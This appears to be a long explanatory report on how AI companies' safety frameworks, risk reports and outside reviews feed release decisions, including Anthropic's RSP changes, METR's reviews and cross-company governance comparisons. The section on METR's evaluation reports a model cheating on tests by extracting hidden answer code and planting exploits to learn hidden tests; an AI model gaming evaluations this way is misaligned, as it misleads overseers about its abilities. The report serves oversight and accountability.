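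Anthropic had added safeguards as a precaution in such cases. Its uncertainty mattered more outside the company, because Anthropic had hoped a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes another of the company's reasons. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pay for very expensive safeguards or pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. That incentive would have affected the Capability Report, where staff had to state whether a model was close to a threshold.

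On 10 February, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the AI R&D-4 research threshold. Two weeks later, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped that threshold and the written case that went with it. The remaining research threshold was a model able to "compress" two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic had previously used this as its working definition of AI R&D-5.

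A sceptic could say that Anthropic moved the threshold just as its models reached it. In the company's favour, it had publicly admitted the difficulty before changing the rule. It was also already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, and these included some of what the missing case would have covered.

### What version 3 changed

Version 2 opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language in version 3, and with it the implied pledge to pause. In version 3.1, issued in April 2026, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The RSO can still recommend a pause, but no finding about a model's abilities automatically triggers one.

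The old pledge was weaker than many people had understood. As Williams and Freund point out, a footnote in version 2 let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3 openly separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, but protecting weights against the most capable states is now only a recommendation for the industry.

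Anthropic also replaced the older reports with Risk Reports, in which it must assess the total risk from its models and how much they add to the risk from other companies' models, and explain why it is continuing. It could therefore report that the industry as a whole was creating an unacceptable risk and still release its model. Version 3.3, from May 2026, refined how Anthropic updates its assessment of a single model between reports.

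An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted it significantly. To count as highly capable, a model must be able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. In February, Anthropic said none of its models required a review, but it was already running trial reviews. Under version 3.2, the trust can ask for a review itself. The trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

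In place of some of the old requirements, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls public but non-binding. One goal was to find ways around its chemical and biological classifiers internally, at least as well as by paying outsiders to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), staff finished this in October, almost three months early, after comparing their automated system with reward programmes that had run from April to September. The goal was specific and had a deadline, but Anthropic both set it and judged whether it had met it.

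### What the critics say

Williams and Freund worry that, without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that halts its own product sends a costly signal that regulators and newspapers would notice. A report in which the company finds the risk unacceptable but defends the release would get much less attention. They also expect some competitors to copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. And Anthropic is still "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

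They still came to view the change more favourably than they had at first, because they had never thought a pause was likely and preferred an honest account of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep. They suggested easy commitments that Anthropic could have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level.

The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3 in a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought conflicted with its stated purpose, objecting that it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei's long reply listed decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including its strict filtering of biological content and its support for California's AI safety law. Those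 decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, but they don't restore the commitment that Calvin criticised it for abandoning.

Under version 2, an admission of doubt had automatic consequences. This gave power to the safety staff who write the assessments, but it also gave everyone else a reason to press them for a more confident answer. Under version 3, staff can admit doubt more easily, but executives are also free to do less about it.

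### What a Risk Report contains

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. It has sections on misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

In the misalignment section, Anthropic bases its conclusion on eight claims. It argues that its models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment that staff know about is unlikely to do much harm, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed. Other claims concern misalignment that appears only in certain situations, deliberate tampering, whether monitoring would prevent a catastrophe, and whether staff have thought of all the important threats.

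Anthropic expresses its confidence in these claims with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". It supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four arguments, some of which it rates as weaker than the claim itself. One is that the training methods were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced the problem. Readers therefore have to judge whether the arguments are independent enough to add up to "very unlikely". If a model behaved well in all the tests because it could tell it was being tested, several of the arguments could fail together, a possibility Anthropic lists among the section's limitations.

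A Risk Report can also correct an earlier one. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and lowered its February verdict, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone who relied on the February verdict had therefore relied on safeguards that were not fully in place. Anthropic told the public itself, as regular reports are supposed to ensure, but only after the fact.

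### What reviewers made of the earlier reports

Before it adopted version 3, Anthropic published a pilot of this kind of report in October 2025. The pilot covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk. It also published two reviews, one by its internal stress-testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, and one by METR, the nonprofit evaluator.

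According to *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts with and without redactions, as well as other internal material. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. By comparing the drafts, METR could judge whether Anthropic had redacted anything that mattered to the argument.

METR later reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the original of 11 February and a second dated 3 March. METR (2026) had substantive criticisms but thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. It published both reviews with a description of how they differed.

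The sharpest disagreement was over the first full Risk Report, from February 2026. In it, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI speeding up research substantially while people still do part of it.

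METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

Anthropic planned changes to the public version in response. METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for them, but still concluded that the report did not adequately support its verdict. It advised readers to use the original review because it assessed the report as METR first received it. Anthropic could therefore correct details, such as the miscounted answer, and still lack a sufficient argument.

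Reviewers have worked under very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers part of the August report and is based only on that report's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept their conclusions. According to thezvi, METR questioned the Risk Report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

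Under new terms that followed in October, six METR employees are to have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic gives up the power to block publication but can still ask METR to redact material in predefined categories, including user data, legal information and details of how its models are built.

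### One conclusion, from evidence to verdict

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic had to say whether AI had doubled the pace of its research. The threshold in version 3 is two years' worth of past progress in one year. Version 3.1 clarifies that this means progress in what AI systems can do, so researchers each working twice as fast wouldn't be enough if they were waiting for computing power. Crossing the threshold no longer requires a pause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by that point Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

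Anthropic tracked several indicators of its research speed. Using figures from the private version of the report, METR calculated that one of them implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. That is 1.5% short of a doubling, a difference far too small for such a measurement to detect.

Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR read and Brinsa describes, was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

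In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than a doubling. Its central estimate supports that sentence, but the sentence leaves out how close the estimate was to a doubling and Anthropic's admission that it might be wrong. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its final verdict, Anthropic said only that the models had not crossed the threshold and that the risk of catastrophe was low.

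Leaders who read the full private section would have seen the doubt, but a director who read only the verdict could have thought the threshold was comfortably ruled out. The answer also depended on the burden of proof. Under version 2, staff had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless they could show it was sufficiently below it. By that standard, an estimate just under two with a plausible chance of exceeding two would have counted as a crossing.

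METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees with part of Anthropic's verdict, that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be true because Anthropic intends the threshold to give warning before the danger arrives.

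METR had also spent 11 weeks investigating how fast Anthropic was moving by October. It saw internal test scores, training metrics and forecasts, and interviewed about 15 staff. Its main public measure was a composite score from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 this had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later rise look larger.

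Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the contributions add together, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, again just below the threshold.

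METR's result does not directly settle the August question because it concerns October, and Anthropic had finished training two more internal models since its July cut-off, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also uses a different baseline from Anthropic's threshold, which refers to the pace of 2018–2024. If progress was already faster in 2024 and 2025 than in the earlier years, doubling the later pace would put Anthropic well past the threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

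Outsiders can't check most of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. The public can see that METR thought the evidence was strong but can't fully check its reasons.

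In a reply on X, McCandlish, the RSO, largely agreed with METR. He thought AI was speeding up the company's research, but that the effect was hard to quantify precisely. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. Scripps News reported that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its research speed within weeks.

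## How do Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI do it?

Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI reveal less than OpenAI and Anthropic, which tell the public which executives decide on a release and what those executives read before deciding. Microsoft and Meta give the job titles of the people who decide. Google refers to a "governance function" without naming its members, and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, names nobody. All four updated their frameworks between February and June 2026, and none of the new versions mentions the chief executive.

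### Microsoft and Meta

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff first screen a model with benchmarks of general ability, such as reasoning and software engineering. They repeat the screening at four points between early training and deployment, and then at least every six months. If a model shows frontier abilities, they test it for dangerous ones and grade it low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft has defined these grades for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. It also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, but staff have no grade to report for these because Microsoft is still working out how to test for them.

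Testers must record their assumptions, how robust their method was, and any concerns about the test's validity. The executives who decide on release receive documentation of the assessment, so they can read a tester's doubts about a weak test unless someone cuts them first.

Along with the documentation, the executives receive a recommendation, which must include arguments that safeguards have brought the model down to low or medium risk, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure deployment. Microsoft doesn't say who writes the recommendation, and it describes only a recommendation in favour of release. Staff who thought a model should wait would presumably not send one, so the executives might never see a written case for waiting.

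The "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the decision. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do, an unusual duty to put in writing. But Microsoft doesn't limit who can be a delegate, so the executives could hand the decision to someone whose bonus depends on the launch.

After adding safeguards, Microsoft staff evaluate the model again to confirm that its grade has fallen to low or medium. This approach has a known weakness, and OpenAI dropped much the same method in 2025, calling it flawed. However, Microsoft's assessments also include adversarial testing, which should expose some weak safeguards.

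Microsoft mentions its board in one sentence of the framework, which places the framework under the company's ordinary corporate governance, including internal audit and board oversight. Microsoft doesn't commit to sending directors the recommendation, and it doesn't mention the Deployment Safety Board, its joint body with OpenAI that reviewed releases in the GPT-4 period. Its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework but has no stated role in individual releases. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists Natasha Crampton in that post.

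Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, gives most of the work to a Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer. Staff test a version of the model without safeguards, and the two executives use the results to rate its risk as "critical", "high" or "moderate or lower". Meta can release a model rated high or critical only if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower.

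Staff then assess the residual risk. The research or product teams involved review this assessment, and a wider group joins them "as needed". The people most likely to want the launch may therefore review the evidence without colleagues from other departments.

Meta contradicts itself about who then approves a deployment. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the director can approve it, but in another, the Chief AI Officer must. The director is also responsible for carrying out the risk assessment, so under the first passage, one person could run the assessment and then approve the release based on it.

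Meta has some checks outside this pair. Every new launch across the company goes through a mandatory risk review, an internal governance team periodically examines how staff manage risk, and the board oversees product and regulatory compliance. Meta doesn't say that the board sees the results for a particular model. It is also developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. Those reports will go to the governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the director, so the last two would receive complaints about models they had approved themselves.

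Meta promises to publish more than Microsoft does. For each frontier release, it will publish a preparedness report, its version of a system card. The report must explain why Meta decided to deploy, describe the internal process behind the recommendation to deploy, and disclose known problems that could make the tests a poor guide to real risks. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement that accompanied Meta's framework, adds that the reports will show where Meta's evaluations fell short.

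Two Meta reports each give the reason for release in one sentence. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (28 April 2026) concludes that Meta's safeguards "reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI", the company's consumer assistant. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) covers a model that had reached the "high" threshold before safeguards, although not for loss of control. It states that Meta's safeguards cut the residual risk to "moderate or lower" in every area, and that the company "therefore" released the model.

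That "therefore" applies Meta's rule accurately, and the conclusion depends entirely on the claim about safeguards. Both reports list the preparedness, red-teaming, alignment and security teams as authors, so the public explanation comes from people close to the tests. But readers can learn from such a sentence only why the rule allowed the release, not whether the same teams had asked for more time.

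### Google and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the evidence in more detail than the people involved. Version 3.1, from April, has two kinds of threshold. Critical Capability Levels mark abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. The new Tracked Capability Levels are lower and mark abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. Staff use "early warning evaluations" to judge how close a model is to either kind. For critical levels, they also set a slightly lower alert threshold, because a model might otherwise reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

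If a model reaches either kind of level, staff write a residual risk assessment. At a critical level they must add a safety case. Google DeepMind is ahead of OpenAI in requiring one for release, since OpenAI still describes safety cases for training runs as an aspiration. But the case can rest partly on the argument that another public model has the same abilities and weaker protections, which makes the added risk look smaller. Google doesn't promise to announce when it uses this argument, whereas OpenAI promises to announce when it adjusts its safeguards because of a rival.

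The assessment then goes to "the appropriate governance function", and Google deploys the model externally only after this function finds the residual risk acceptable. On paper, this gives the function more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice OpenAI's leaders can reject. Google doesn't disclose whether the function is a committee or a single executive, who appoints it, or whether it is independent of the product teams. It mentions "escalation procedures" but not who handles escalated decisions, so it is unclear whether a senior executive could overrule the function. The same question came up over the 2023 launch of Bard, Google's first chatbot to rival ChatGPT.

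Google added a one-paragraph governance section in this version. The company states that it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews, but it doesn't list the responsibilities. The section doesn't mention the board, though directors may be among the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review updates to the framework. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an overall improvement but called the governance section thin and saw little external accountability.

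The governance function can also accept the risk of a small release to trusted testers without a full capability assessment. For models that could speed up AI research, it must approve both outside release and high-risk internal uses, such as automating that research. Google doesn't require this approval to develop these models further.

xAI published its framework on 30 June. In it, xAI (2026) commits to estimating both the probability and the severity of harm for each risk it tracks. This is a real addition, since OpenAI doesn't ask its advisory group for a probability. But xAI doesn't publish the level of risk it would accept. It refers to "risk tiers" and thresholds without defining them, so nobody outside can compare an estimate with a limit.

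xAI makes evaluations a condition of public release and promises to document the results. The final decision, it explains, reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It doesn't say whose judgement. It names no reviewer and no decider, and it doesn't require a recommendation or mention a board. The phrase "risk owners" appears only in the section on incidents, where xAI describes assigning people to reduce known risks and watch for emergencies. These people may also have a say in launches, but xAI hasn't said so. Its governance section consists of two sentences about internal structures and legal reviews.

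xAI's testing schedule is also loose. The company commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year, and "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model. In a year with several updates, xAI could release a new version based on those smaller evaluations and a full assessment of an older model.

### Six companies compared

The table covers what each company has published, so a company marked "No rule" may still have an internal one.

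| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Board's role | Documents required | Is dissent recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Can reverse decisions; a committee can demand reports | Capabilities Report; Safeguards Report where needed; the group's recommendation | No rule |
| Anthropic | Staff who comment on the draft; outside experts in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives Risk Reports; must approve in advance if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | Risk Report; system card | Partly: comments go to the chief executive, the board and the trust |
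| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | The same function accepts the risk; no other decider named | Not mentioned | Residual risk assessment; safety case at critical levels | No rule |
| Microsoft | Not named | Executive Officers for AI governance, or delegates | General oversight | Capability assessments before and after safeguards; recommendation | No rule, but testers must note concerns about tests |
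| Meta | Research or product teams; other reviewers as needed | Chief AI Officer or, in one passage, the Director of Alignment and Risk | Oversees product and regulatory compliance | Risk assessments; public preparedness report | No rule |
| xAI | Not named | Not named | Not mentioned | A record of results | No rule |

The last column has the fewest entries. Like OpenAI, most of the companies say nothing about dissent, and only Anthropic commits to passing reviewers' comments up to its leaders. The others could do the same with little effort.

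Only OpenAI gives its board a stated power to reverse a release, and that power is of little use if directors hear about a problem late. At the other companies, even directors who heard in time would have to rely on the board's general authority, with no procedure for using it on a model.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at SaferAI, tries to measure such gaps. It sorts 65 criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Each criterion has a checklist, on which a framework scores from 0%, if it doesn't mention the subject, to 100%. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a vague one ("we may consider").

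The overall scores were low, with a median of 18% across the twelve frameworks. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18% and xAI 16%. SaferAI accepts that a young field will fall short of standards borrowed from much older industries.

Of the groups, governance bears most directly on release recommendations. It covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, the board, culture and transparency. Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. Google's low score fits its text, which sets out a detailed procedure for the evidence but almost none for the people involved.

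The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft was one of three companies that scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. The researchers found it unclear at most companies who makes the final decision on a launch or can veto it. They also scored promises to halt development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, with 50% each, though xAI said only that it "may temporarily" shut a system down.

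Companies also need ways to report problems to someone outside the chain of command, and their frameworks offer few. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. For governance, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%, the widest gap among the four groups of criteria. So most of the missing rules already exist in writing at one competitor or another. That weakens the excuse that the science is too young, because a company doesn't need better science to name the person who decides.

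The scores are out of date because SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy before version 3 and scored earlier versions of the Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI policies than the ones described here. Newer versions can be stronger or weaker. For example, SaferAI gave xAI credit for a concrete limit on harm, of more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage, but xAI's June 2026 framework contains no such figure.

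A more basic limit is that the study grades only what companies write. Google could have an excellent committee that it has chosen not to describe and still score 12%. A company can also score well and break its commitments. The study's example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The criteria give credit for a commitment even if the company has set its threshold too high to catch anything. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that finished third overall.

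SaferAI placed Meta a point above Google DeepMind, but rankings that count companies' conduct came out differently. The blog ailabwatch, which also considers things like research and model cards, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader assessment by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade.

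Companies have little incentive to make their frameworks more detailed. Under California's law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although the researchers point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. If a company names its decider, sets a numerical limit and promises to record dissent, a regulator can check all three, whereas a promise of "an overall judgment" gives the regulator almost nothing to check.

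## What gets lost between the test results and the summary?

A company's framework may specify which documents reach the chief executive, but the people who write those documents decide what to cut. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 200 pages long, but its main safety verdict fits in one sentence saying that the model crosses neither the threshold for automating research nor the one for helping a state's weapons programme.

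The evidence about what gets lost comes from published system cards, outside evaluators and reviewers who saw some of the private material. Executives may have read more than the public did. For Opus 4.6, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received both the staff's report and a critique of it by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team.

### Verdicts without margins

A threshold reduces a range of possible abilities to a yes or no. One of Anthropic's research tests asked Opus 4.6 to speed up a kernel, a small routine that does heavy computation. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 8 hours to make the code 200 times faster and about 40 hours to reach 300 times. The model's best result was 190 times with Anthropic's standard supporting software and 427 times with an experimental setup. By those estimates, the same model did either slightly less than a day's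 expert work or more than a week's, depending on the software around it.

Anthropic admitted that it was in a "gray zone" where the margin to the threshold was unclear, and expected that models in the near future would probably cross it. But its formal answer was still that the threshold had not been crossed. An executive who hears only that answer, without the forecast, may think there is plenty of time to build stronger safeguards and see no reason to start now.

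Doubts about one model can also be missing from the summary for the next. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, the executive summary for Claude Opus 5 covered these weapons in two sentences, in which Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 did not have the more dangerous capabilities and posed no more of this risk than Mythos 5. That comparison is reasonable, but it is only as reliable as the judgement about Mythos 5, and the summary leaves out Anthropic's doubts about that judgement.

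### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In one of them, "The Last Ones", an attacker takes over a corporate network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

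Ten attempts are too few to establish a rate, so shortening "3 successes in 10 attempts" to "succeeds 30% of the time" is misleading. If each attempt was independent and had the same chance of success, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, using a standard 95% confidence interval.

How much that uncertainty matters depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Someone who can keep trying unnoticed has about an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts if the true rate is 7%, and a 97% chance if it is 30%. An attacker whose first failure sets off an alarm may get only one attempt, so the difference between 7% and 65% matters a great deal.

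AISI's range was closer to the easier situation, since it had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for actions that would trigger alerts. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. It also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), and the model was still getting further with more tokens when it reached the cap. An accurate summary can still be slanted if it mentions only the lack of defenders, which makes the result less alarming, or only the continued improvement, which makes it more alarming.

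Across all ten attempts, the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Counting only finished attacks would make Opus 4.6 look harmless, even though it got halfway through on average.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 successes for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of improvement, because no model, including the earlier version, had solved that range before. A summary should therefore name the exact version tested, especially when staff have tested an unfinished model.

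### How METR counted cheating

Summaries rarely include the rules that a score depends on. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

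METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR considers an attempt cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see. METR then had to decide how to count these attempts.

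| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given; far outside the range the tests can measure reliably |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. The top of the estimate's interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

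Counting cheating as failure shows how well the model works within the rules, which is what matters to an ordinary customer. Counting it as success shows whether the model can get the result by any means, which may matter more to a security team, since breaking into a test's software is itself a hacking skill. METR warned that the amount of cheating also depends on how its prompts and instructions are worded, so different wording might have changed all three estimates.

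METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond existing models at software and research tasks, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. A summary that gave the 11.3-hour estimate as the reason would misrepresent how METR reached its conclusion.

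A summary that calls an evaluation "independent" can also leave out the company's control over what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR understood that the team was checking for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR cautioned the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

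### Staff surveys as evidence

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with 30 tries at each. Anthropic said it could no longer use its existing cyber benchmarks to track progress. Most of its automated research tests were saturated too, and the company planned to stop using many of them.

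Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether, within three months, better tools and supporting software could make the model a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. On page 14 of the system card, Anthropic reports that none of the 16 thought the model could do the whole job. In the original answers, on page 186, 11 thought it unlikely, 3 thought it likely, and 2 thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who thought it likely or already possible, and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

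METR accepted Anthropic's verdict but did not accept the survey as evidence for it. METR pointed out that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a less than 50% chance. All 16 people could have chosen that answer and still thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

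METR also thought the survey could nudge people towards reassuring answers. Staff could see from its title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR considered the 50% cut-off a significant problem, and the framing and follow-up minor ones. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

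The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, but Anthropic left out "modest" in its Risk Report. That made the result sound more reassuring, because people who doubt that modest improvements would be enough may think that large ones would be.

Sixteen people are also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all 16 had said no at the start, that would still be compatible with about a fifth of staff saying yes. But Anthropic deliberately chose them from general research and infrastructure roles, because it thought its heaviest users might have work that was unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who have barely used a model can't judge it well.

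Surveys can still be useful. Anthropic's staff described weaknesses that a benchmark might miss, such as poor judgement about simple solutions and difficulty managing a week's work with ordinary ambiguities. But "none of the 16" is a summary of opinions, even though it sounds like a measurement. Those opinions came from employees of the company that wanted to release the model, some of whom changed their answers after a conversation with it.

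Anthropic continued to survey staff, and in April, for Claude Mythos Preview, one of 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Earlier, thezvi had agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with the decision to release the model, but argued that the system for making such decisions had broken down because the formal tests could no longer reveal much. He thought every other company's system was worse.

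### Low scores that don't mean low ability

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out, and someone who sees only the score can't tell which. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch, 2025) collects cases in which better elicitation changed the results.

Anthropic's testers scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24 on a set of AI research tasks. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable but didn't explain why. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and the success rate on one set rose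 from 5% to 100%.

Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, because the public information doesn't allow a systematic comparison. He also accepted that Meta was right to conclude its model lacked dangerous cyber abilities. But Meta's evidence didn't support that conclusion, and the same method could miss a dangerous model.

The format of a test can also hide progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked at how OpenAI reported a virology test for its o3 model. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's developer, SecureBio, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An executive who saw only OpenAI's comparison would have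 concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

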